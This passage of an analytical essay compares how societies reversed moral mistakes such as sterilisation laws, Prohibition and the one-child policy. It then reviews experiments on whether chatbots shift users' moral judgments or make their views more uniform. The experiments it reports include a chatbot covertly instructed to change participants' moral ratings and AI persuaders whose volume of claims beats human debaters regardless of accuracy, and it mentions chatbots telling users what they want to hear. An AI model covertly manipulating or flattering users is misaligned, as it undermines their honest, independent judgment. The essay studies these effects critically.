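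Qin and Wang describe an effect of two births per 1,000 as limited. That is fair compared with forecasts that a national two-child policy could bring almost 20 million extra births in its first year, but it is an increase of nearly a fifth from the starting rate of 11 per 1,000. Many couples did not want a second child. China Daily (2011) found that 8,430 households in Yicheng, about 12.5% of those eligible, had given up their right to one.

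For thirty years China had a two-child trial to compare with its one-child policy, but made little use of it. About a dozen other counties had started similar trials, but most of them switched to the general rural policy from the late 1980s. Four places, including Yicheng, kept two-child rules. Liang considered the other three unsuitable for study because one was too remote, one had a large ethnic minority population and one had interrupted its trial. Researchers had published favourable comparisons of Yicheng by 2009. Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades* describes how little attention the government paid to Liang. The government relaxed the one-child rule in November 2013 for couples in which one partner was an only child, announced in October 2015 that it would end the rule, and allowed all married couples two children from January 2016.

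By then officials worried mainly about an ageing population, and births did not recover. China's National Bureau of Statistics counted about 18 million births in 2016 and about 9 million in 2023. The whole decline cannot be blamed on the old policy, since births have also fallen very low in neighbouring countries that never had such a limit. In Yicheng the birth rate had dropped from 19 per 1,000 in 1972 to 12 in 1980, before the one-child rule could have had much effect. N-IUSSP's *30 years of experience of the two-child policy in Yicheng, China*, which summarises Qin and Wang's findings, concludes that it may be too late to change the ageing trend simply by raising the number of children allowed.

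If dropping the limit adds few births, the limit itself may have prevented fewer than either its defenders or its critics supposed. That would make the policy less of an error, in that it did less to undermine the society that adopted it. But a milder rule might then have achieved nearly the same result, which removes much of the excuse for the forced abortions and sterilisations that nobody can now reverse.

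### A fast change that people still approve of

Families in some parts of China stopped binding their daughters' feet about as quickly as any society has given up an old custom. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996), as quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society*, reports that in a rural area south of Beijing, 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did. A 1929 survey of more than 500 families in Tinghsien, reported by World History Encyclopedia, found that almost all women over 40 and about half of all females had bound feet.

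The harm of footbinding had been evident for centuries, since it hurt from the first day and left women with permanent difficulty walking. Imperial bans had failed. In Mackie's account, families continued because they expected that a daughter with natural feet would not marry. As with duelling, no family could easily give up the custom alone.

Reformers broke the convention with a pledge. Parents who joined an anti-foot-binding association promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. If 50 families with similar numbers of sons and daughters make this promise together, their daughters will have potential husbands even if the rest of the district keeps binding. A group whose children can marry each other can therefore start with far less than the third of the population needed in the duelling example. Mackie also credits education about the harm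 and pressure from foreign opinion.

Other scholars doubt that the pledges fully explain the end of footbinding. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* examines whether changes in the work that girls and women did better explain both the custom and its end. *Footbinding as Fashion*, a review of a book by the historian John Shepherd, reports that he questions several long-standing explanations. If changes in girls' work ended the custom, the pledges may have received credit for a decline that had already begun.

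Whatever the cause, few people today would want foot-binding back, or say that China should have moved more slowly to compare results for another century. A girl whose parents waited another ten years to be sure would have had her feet bound in the meantime. Even this reversal came too late for the women over 40 in Tinghsien.

### What these cases cannot show

This section covers sterilisation, Prohibition and the one-child policy because people reversed them. They can help to explain how a society corrects a mistake, but they cannot show that fast changes are usually mistaken. Someone who picked only fast changes that people still approve of, such as the end of foot-binding, could argue just as easily that fast changes are usually right. Someone could also list slow mistakes, starting with slavery, which lasted for centuries.

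If a society made 100 fast moral changes and 100 slow ones, and 10 in each group were mistakes, the error rate would be 10% at either speed. But a historian who studied only the fast changes that the society later regretted would see nothing but mistakes. Even a complete list of known mistakes could mislead. After a fast change, many people remember how things were before, so they may recognise nine of the ten fast mistakes but only five of the ten slow ones. Fast changes would then account for 9 of the 14 known mistakes, or 64%, without being any riskier.

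The four histories here fall far short of a fair test. A fair test would choose norm changes by their speed, before anyone looked at how they turned out. It would also include changes whose outcome people still dispute, and decide which sense of moral error applied to each.

Choosing cases by success creates the same problem. Mackie recommends using the methods that worked against foot-binding in campaigns against female genital cutting. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but one success cannot show how often pledges fail. Differences within a single case are somewhat more informative, because they do not depend on which countries someone picked. Indiana halted sterilisation while other states continued, American cities enforced the same amendment differently, and Yicheng had different rules from its neighbours.

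### Comparing the timing

The table counts years from the first law in Indiana, Sweden and China. For Prohibition, it counts the years to the first signal and to reversal from the start of the national ban in 1920. The first signal is the earliest clear one described above, so the true delay may be shorter.

| Case | Years to adoption | Years to first signal | Years to reversal | Variation that survived |
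|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation in the United States | 20, from Indiana's law to *Buck v. Bell* | Less than 1, a prisoner's resistance | 67, Indiana's final repeal | States without such laws; Britain |
| Sterilisation in Sweden | 7, from the first law to the second | 13, the ombudsman's criticism | 41 | Doctors who rarely applied for it; countries that refused such laws |
| Prohibition | About 20, from 15% of counties to the whole country | 5, the surge in prosecutions | Nearly 14 | Large differences in local enforcement |
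| One-child policy | About 1, by central order | 4, Liang's proposal | About 35 | Yicheng and a few other areas |
| End of foot-binding | About 30 in one rural area | None so far | Not reversed | Older women with bound feet living beside younger women without |

For all three policies, most of the delay before reversal came after the first signal. Sweden took 28 years to act on its ombudsman's criticism, and China took about 31 to adopt something like Liang's proposal nationally. By finding moral mistakes sooner, a tool would have shortened only the smaller part of the delay. It might also have shortened the rest if it had made the harm harder to ignore. Newspaper articles did this in Sweden in 1997, but the law had already been gone for two decades.

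Variation was not enough either, because Sweden could look at Britain, and Beijing at Yicheng, without having to act on what they saw. Comparison mattered most in the United States, where a city or state could respond to the evidence on its own. This gives some support to the traditionalist's demand for variety, provided the groups that differ also have the power to decide for themselves.

Legal coercion extended the norm to people who would never have accepted it, and it let officials place the burdens on those least able to object. But it also left records and gave opponents specific laws to repeal. Swedish researchers could count coerced patients because the state had kept their files, and Americans ended the national ban on alcohol with a single amendment.

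Users can ignore a chatbot's default moral advice without risking the fines or forced operations that these laws could bring, so the worst harms described here are much less likely. But if many users absorb a mistaken norm, there is no statute to repeal and possibly no record of who followed the advice. Foot-binding may be the closer parallel, since no law required it and ending it meant changing what families expected of each other.

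Every mistaken policy here had opponents from early on. In the faster reversals, they could do more than object. American voters could elect a governor who opposed Prohibition, and juries could refuse to convict. Chinese parents who joined a pledge gave each other's children someone to marry. A Swedish patient in an asylum could do none of this, and Liang could run one county but not change the policy that covered the rest of the country. With so few cases this is only a hypothesis, but protecting dissent may require giving dissenters some room to live by a different norm, as well as letting them speak.

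## Whether conversations with AI change moral judgments

A chatbot cannot fine anyone or order an operation, so it can spread a norm only by changing what people think is right. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, researchers began testing whether chatbots can do this.

### Early tests of advice and writing help

In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. They then showed each American participant one of six such answers and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, someone can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger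 off a bridge. Most people normally approve of switching the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

In both versions, people were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an answer in favour of it. In the bridge version, the advice changed which side had the majority. Telling some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor made almost no difference. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

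The experiment by Krügel and colleagues has several weaknesses. They recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They announced this rule in advance, but it excluded people who skimmed the advice, who were probably less affected by it. Everyone received advice, so the experiment measured the difference between two groups, not how far either moved from its ordinary view. Participants read a screenshot and could not reply, and nobody checked their views again later. ChatGPT also wrote the text attributed to the moral advisor, so the experiment compared two labels, not a chatbot's advice with a human's.

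Ikeda (2024) followed this up with two studies of 1,925 people in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, but some decisions did not change, particularly those based on negative emotions. If that result holds more widely, chatbots may have less effect on norms based on disgust or anger.

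People can also pick up an opinion from an AI that helps them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's older GPT-3 model, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

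In a survey after the task, 45% of participants with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average shift was *d* = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. At *d* = 0.22, a random participant with the favourable assistant would give a more favourable answer than a random one who wrote alone about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

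Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. But the experiment used a deliberately strong slant and a single topic, and the survey came within minutes.

A follow-up published in March 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, which are closer to moral norms, and attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text, and that warning people about the bias made no meaningful difference.

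### A chatbot told to shift moral ratings

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the traditionalist's worry. The researchers asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant.

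After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, the controls, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The participant then rated the act again, and 47 of the 53 rated all eight acts a third time about two weeks later.

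The participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, for strictness. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. These are the average ratings of the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation and came back:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
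| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless topic (control) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

For all 47 people who came back, leniency ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted two weeks and grew.

Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation that the steady control average does not rule out. A moral rating reflects partly a settled view and partly chance, such as a passing mood. Someone who rates an act at 8 may be feeling harsh that day, and her next rating will probably be a little lower even if nobody argues with her. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, so regression and persuasion both moved ratings in the same direction. The control average combines high and low ratings, so their movements cancel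 out and it stays near 5.4 however much regression occurs.

If *x* is the average first rating of a group of acts, *m* is the overall average, and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings of the same acts, the expected second rating without any persuasion is

m + ρ(x − m)

If *m* is 5.4, as in the control, and *ρ* is 0.8, an invented value, the leniency ratings would fall from 7.49 to 7.07 by chance alone, slightly further than they actually fell. The strictness ratings would rise from 3.19 to only 3.63, which is about a third of their actual rise to 4.44. Over five minutes, people remember their first answer, so the correlation is probably closer to 1, which would leave little room for regression. Over two weeks it is probably lower.

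Teng and colleagues address this problem in their supplement by splitting the control ratings at 5 so that they can compare similar ratings. In the first five minutes, high control ratings did not fall significantly, while ratings of acts that the chatbot had defended did. The difference between the two was only just significant (*p* = 0.045, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The evidence for a shift towards strictness was clearer (*p* = 0.008). The immediate effect is therefore probably real.

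The supplement's argument about the two-week result is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly while the leniency ratings held steady. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings were falling toward the ones the chatbot had lowered, the gap between them was closing. A proper test would compare the change from the first rating to the third in both groups, and the supplement does not report one. The claim that the leniency effect grew therefore has little support. The strictness effect is more likely to have lasted, because regression alone could explain the rise to 4.67 only if *ρ* were as low as 0.33.

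Thinking about an act for five minutes might change a rating whichever way the chatbot leaned, and a conversation about pets does not control for that. A chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side would have been a better comparison. The researchers also picked acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, with only moderate confidence. People may hold firmer views on the norms that traditionalists care about most.

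Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and those ratings changed much less. The chatbot's overall effect on these ratings was small just after the conversation and undetectable two weeks later. This is a reason to doubt that the conversations changed a norm, because communities uphold norms through approval and blame. Someone who finds the teacher's conduct slightly less immoral but wants the same penalty will enforce the old rule much as before.

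### A chatbot told to stay neutral

Ordinary users rarely talk to a chatbot that someone has secretly instructed to change their morals. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, researchers also built the moral direction into the model. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested something closer to everyday use.

Researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation. Before advising on their second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" by helping the person reason without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed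 AI-written summary of the considerations instead. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them.

The questionnaire follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts human values into four broad groups. Openness to change (OC) covers independence and novelty, and self-enhancement (SE) covers achievement and power. Together they make up personal focus. Social focus combines conservation (CO), which covers tradition, conformity and security, with self-transcendence (ST), which covers care for other people and the wider world. The study measures each group relative to the person's average answer, because someone who rates everything highly has no particular priorities, and then calculates

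personal focus score = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

The weights are the numbers of questions about each group.

People who talked with ChatGPT moved toward personal focus by 0.43 points more than those who read the fixed summary (*d* = 0.51). The difference was 0.38 points for Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.37). On the next dilemma, which everyone answered without AI help, the differences were between −0.06 and +0.08 and no longer significant. Although participants had moved in the same direction, they had not detectably come to share the same priorities.

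A traditionalist has reason to care about this direction, because many inherited norms put family, faith or community ahead of personal advancement. A chatbot that regularly moved people toward personal focus could weaken many of these norms at once, even if it never criticised any of them. In the example, the young man's ambition would count for a little more and the family's reputation for a little less.

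The detailed results support this worry less clearly. Self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points, which contributes about 0.24 points under the formula, more than half of the total shift. Ratings of the items about caring for others hardly changed, and the relative importance of those items fell mainly because ratings of other items rose. Participants seem to have become keener on success for a few minutes, without clearly becoming less caring. Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people recommended, so nobody knows whether the young man would have received different advice.

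The conversations took 3.7 minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think could explain part of the shift. The interaction itself may also matter. Rahman and colleagues note that interactive suggestions in the 2026 study of biased writing assistants moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. Nobody in their own experiment discussed the dilemma with another person, so talking it through with a human might have produced the same shift.

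A shift that disappears by the next task could still affect decisions, because people often consult a chatbot just before they make one. Someone who discussed every family decision with a chatbot might give slightly more weight to personal goals each time, even if her underlying values never changed. This possibility needs testing, particularly with people's own dilemmas, where feelings are stronger and relatives can argue back.

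### How AI compares with human persuaders

Friends, teachers, preachers and newspapers also change moral opinions, so AI's effect matters to the argument mainly if it is larger, longer-lasting or more widespread than theirs. The best direct comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026 that reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. Each effect below is relative to a neutral conversation with a chatbot.

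| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 earlier conversations | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
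| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 to 14 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

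This last result matters for error correction because, if people cannot tell true claims from false ones during the conversation, many plausible arguments may persuade them of a mistaken norm as effectively as of a sound one. But it is uncertain how far a finding about policy applies to morals, since facts can change someone's view of whether a punishment deters crime more easily than her view of whether anyone deserves it.

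In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Most of both effects had gone, though AI influence lasted somewhat better. Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI influence may last longer than human influence, because an earlier study found that people's conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days. That comparison is much weaker, since the earlier study used different methods.

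None of these experiments compared AI with television, newspapers or film. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a single political advertisement can have only a modest effect, but that differences in reach tend to matter more than differences in persuasiveness. If 5% of adults had a persuasive conversation with a chatbot that left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, the average opinion in the country would move by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points. A television campaign that reached 80% of adults and left a shift of only 0.2 points would move the average by 0.16 points. If half of all adults had such conversations with the chatbot, the average would move by 0.95 points, far more than with the campaign.

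Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, so wide reach is plausible. But most of their conversations are not about morals, and few involve a model instructed to persuade. People who aren't being paid to take part also seem unlikely to spend fourteen minutes on a sustained argument.

### From one person's rating to a shared norm

A small lasting change in average support can matter a great deal if a norm is near a tipping point. Suppose support for a new norm follows a bell curve with an average of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and people follow the norm if their support is above 50. About 40% of people then follow it, and a lasting shift of 1.9 points in the average raises that to about 44%. A rise of that size usually changes little, but in the earlier duelling example, where the new rule became worth following only once a third of people had switched,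 a rise from 32% to 36% would have made it spread by itself.

Whether such a shift lasts depends partly on what happens when people return to the chatbot. Each new conversation might only restore what had faded since the last one, or the effects might build up over years. Every experiment described here measured the effect of one or a few sessions, and none tracked a moral judgment for more than about two weeks.

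A norm also has to pass from person to person. If 100 people adopt it after talking with a chatbot, and each adopter goes on to win over *R* others on average, where *R* is below 1, the eventual total is

100 / (1 − R)

This comes to 200 people if *R* is 0.5, and 1,000 if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the norm keeps spreading until there is no one left to reach, and even a small initial effect could matter. These experiments did not measure *R*, because they did not test whether participants later influenced their friends or children.

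Writing assistants are one possible route for AI's influence to spread. Jakesch and colleagues point out that other people read what users write with their help. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies a related effect, in which AI help changes how readers perceive writers and their opinions. People might then misjudge what their neighbours believe, even if those beliefs have not changed.

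Such misjudgments could keep a norm in place after private opinion has turned against it, as in the earlier example of the commune whose parents kept quiet. If a chatbot privately convinces a thousand parents that the norm is wrong, each may go on obeying it because none can see that the others have changed their minds.

There is also little evidence about behaviour. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. Giving a few pence to a popular charity is also much easier than defying one's family or community.

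In all of these studies, researchers controlled the setting and picked the topics. In ordinary life, people bring their own problems to a chatbot, ask leading questions, ignore answers they dislike and discuss the matter with others afterwards. Any of these could weaken the effect, but trust built up over months of use could strengthen it. A field experiment could give randomly chosen users a chatbot with a different moral default for a year, then compare their opinions and conduct, and those of their friends, with everyone else's. The users would have to give informed consent, and those who agree may not respond as other users would.

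## Whether AI systems push users toward the same moral views

Even if a chatbot can change one person's moral judgment, its users may not end up agreeing with each other. The worry about uniformity conflates three possibilities: one model may give all its users similar answers, models from different companies may give similar answers, and users may come to hold similar moral views. Only the third would remove the variation a society needs to compare norms.

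Suppose ten friends rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 10 and then ask the same chatbot about it. If its answer raises every rating by 1, the friends disagree exactly as much as before. If each friend instead moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the chatbot's own rating *m*, a rating of *v* becomes

v + k(m − v)

and the spread of the ratings shrinks to 1 − *k* of its former size. With *k* = 0.1, ten such conversations would cut the spread to 0.9^10, or about 35%, provided the effects lasted. The chatbot may give everyone the same answer in both cases, so researchers have to measure the users to tell them apart. Users can also converge when models disagree, for example if nearly everyone in a country uses the same one.

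### One model, many users

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the chatbots gave similar replies to everyone. On a scale of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, one model's replies to different people about the same dilemma averaged between 0.88 and 0.90, while the people's own messages averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. The replies were similar partly because every conversation opened with the same scripted question. Despite this similarity, the users' value priorities did not detectably converge.

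A larger comparison, by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, set models against a crowd. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters had given 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, and the researchers asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as the commenters had given. For each dilemma they calculated

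Δ = |share of people who find the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

If 70% of commenters approve of an act and the model always approves, the gap, Δ, is 0.3. The best single models had an average gap of 0.25. They matched people well when nearly all the commenters agreed. When commenters split about evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 0.34, and even the best models often repeated a single verdict, usually that the act was acceptable.

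The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values mentioned in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten values were on both lists, so the models mostly appealed to popular values and left out the less common ones.

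Answers from 32 people will naturally vary more than 32 answers from one adviser, and a priest would probably repeat himself too. But if people all ask the same chatbot instead of their own priest, aunt or colleague, its narrow range of answers replaces the variety among those advisers.

### Different companies, similar leanings

Russo and colleagues also pooled verdicts from different models into a panel. If the models disagreed with each other much as people do, the panel's verdicts should have been close to people's. The average gap was 0.22, only slightly smaller than for the best single models, and it was still about 0.3 on evenly split dilemmas. Switching between companies' models therefore reproduces little of the disagreement among people.

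*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, the comparison with Americans described earlier, shows what the companies' models share and where they differ. It tested 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each model rated 116 scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and for most models each score was the average of ten answers. In one scene, a student copies a classmate's exam answers. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The American ratings came from a survey published in 2015.

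The models leaned toward liberty as well as care and fairness. They differed most from the Americans on loyalty, rating violations of it less severely. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the Americans. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American average. The companies' models still formed separate clusters, so this trend does not show that the companies are converging on one another.

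The American average is an imperfect baseline because it is a decade older than the newest models in the study, so some of the gap may reflect changes in American opinion. It also hides disagreement among Americans, and a model that is lenient about disloyalty may agree with millions of them. The study cannot show whether the leanings come from the text the models first learned from or from later training. One suggested explanation for the leniency is that scenes about loyalty often set it against honesty, which developers deliberately encourage in models.

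*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined the choices models make in dilemmas, because ratings of wrongness may not predict what a model advises. The researchers took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the main value behind each option, then sorted the resulting 2,288 values into four groups: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then each had to pick one option in every dilemma.

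For any two headings *i* and *j*, the winning rate is

R_ij = (times the model picks *i* over *j*) / (dilemmas that set *i* against *j*)

A heading's overall score is the average of its winning rates against the other three. In an invented example, if growth won 60% of its contests with connection, 55% with security and 50% with achievement, its score would be 55%. In the actual results, the benevolence and connection heading scored significantly lower than each of the others for all three models. Growth also beat security, but did not differ significantly from achievement. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the models were not simply picking whichever option came first.

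This resembles the temporary shift toward personal priorities that Rahman and colleagues found in users, but the study did not compare AI advice with human advice. People who ask strangers whether to leave a friendship may describe friendships that most readers would tell them to leave. In that case, human advisers would also choose growth over connection. The method also assigns only one value to each option, although someone might move to a city both to grow and to be near a sister.

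Similar scores also do not mean that models give the same advice. If two models each choose growth over connection in 60 of the same 100 dilemmas, they could agree on all 100 or on as few as 20. Agreement on a specific dilemma matters to a person facing it, such as someone deciding whether to move, but a shared average leaning could matter for a whole society even if the models often disagreed about particular cases.

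Some agreement is likely because developers train their models on much of the same text. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that predicting the next word favours whatever is already common in that text. Later training can reduce variety further. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites research in which models had less conceptual variety after this training than before.

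The way companies gather feedback may keep the range of moral views in their models narrow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that many leading models share similar preferences, so the usual ways of collecting data fail to capture how much people's preferences vary. If raters see four candidate answers that all put autonomy first, their ratings cannot show that some raters would have put family first.

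### Whether users become more alike

Most of the evidence that AI makes people more alike concerns writing and ideas. Sourati and colleagues describe an experiment in which Indian participants wrote about topics such as food with an AI's help. Their essays became more like those of American participants and lost references to local rituals and symbols. In another study, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, but their ideas were more like one another's. Sourati and colleagues also report that writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers have become less varied.

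People's essays can become more alike without their moral convictions converging. An Indian student may accept an AI's bland sentence about a festival and still celebrate the festival as her grandmother did. The review's main evidence on attitudes comes from Jakesch and colleagues' test of a deliberately slanted writing assistant. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks long-term studies of how relying on AI changes the way people think. Such studies matter here because moral norms would probably take years to converge.

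The most direct test of whether opinions converge, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), is about policy. It had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models from different companies. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month, and the rest discussed travel. The six models changed opinions in very similar ways, with no significant overall differences between them.

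Yet the opinions of people who discussed policy with a chatbot did not become more alike. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, though the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). The researchers compared this with earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, in which ordinary citizens read balanced material and discussed it in small groups. In those polls, the standard deviation fell by 0.13 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points. That gap stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations. Each person had only one conversation of about ten minutes, so the results cannot show what years of use would do.

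One experiment on moral dilemmas gives more support to the worry. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 variations on the trolley problem. Some participants first heard actors on a video call, posing as fellow participants, all give the same answer. Others heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI, although a hidden experimenter was playing recordings. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers the researchers expected participants to reject.

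People conformed to the supposed AI about as much as to the actors when it gave a sentence or two of reasoning, and less when it gave only an answer. If everyone who hears the same reasoned answer moves toward it, their judgments become more alike, at least for the moment. But participants answered immediately, so some may have gone along without changing their minds. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper confusingly describes its conformity score as agreement with people who had heard no advice, even though the advice was meant to contradict those people's judgments.

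A chatbot can also pull people together by being neutral. In the simulated groups of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to stay neutral drew opinions toward the middle. The pull was stronger in like-minded groups, whose members had reinforced each other's views. This would be welcome in a group that had talked itself into a conspiracy theory. But a small religious community with unusual rules about marriage is also like-minded and far from the middle. If its members drifted toward the average, its neighbours would have one fewer alternative to compare with their own rules. Real communities, unlike the simulated groups, have schools, clergy and families that pull the other way.

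### Chatbots that follow their users

Users also influence the model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated a motion with a chatbot that took a different position. Their ratings changed by 0.12 points more than those of people who read fixed statements, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points. Largely because of this shift, the average distance between person and chatbot fell from 3.46 points to 1.71.

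A chatbot that defers to each user cannot easily push them all toward the same moral views. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their participants' views stayed different because chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do. Users can also ask a chatbot to answer from within a particular faith or political outlook. Popular chatbots can now remember earlier conversations, which gives them more information for adapting to each user. Someone who dislikes one company's defaults can also try another company's chatbot.

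These are real obstacles to convergence, but they depend on users revealing what they think. A devout woman who has told the chatbot about her faith may get advice that respects it, while her undecided son, who only asks whether he has to visit his parents every week, gets the default answer. Moral defaults probably matter most to people who have not made up their minds, and young people often haven't.

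### Differences without comparison

Personalisation could preserve people's differences and still make mistakes harder to find. In the earlier example, one region kept young children indoors and its neighbour let them play outside. Suppose a mother in the stricter region asks a chatbot why her teenage son is anxious. If the chatbot gave everyone the same answer, that answer might include the comparison between the regions. If the answer were tailored to her strong approval of keeping children indoors, it might cover phones and schoolwork instead. A father in the other region would get reassurance about his own region's habits. The two regions would keep their norms without learning from each other.

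Advice tailored to individuals can also produce the wrong kind of variety. If every household on a street follows different advice about its elderly parents, the street has no shared norm whose results anyone could observe. This matters a great deal for norms that work only when most people follow them, though little for private choices such as a child's bedtime.

Uniform answers also make bad advice easier to notice. If a chatbot gives everyone the same bad advice about marriage, a journalist can ask the same question, print the answer and start an argument about it. No outsider sees enough to notice a pattern when a million couples get different bad advice based on their past conversations. How often either happens is unknown, since none of the experiments described here tested whether personalised advice stops people from learning about other groups.

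### Pluralistic alignment and its costs

Companies usually train one model on the combined preferences of many people. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of variety in AI output, Dhingra (2026) notes that this averaging produces models that fail to distinguish between users. Pluralistic alignment instead tries to make models reflect the range of human values. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed three versions of it. A model can set out several reasonable views in a single answer, adopt a particular perspective on request, or vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population.

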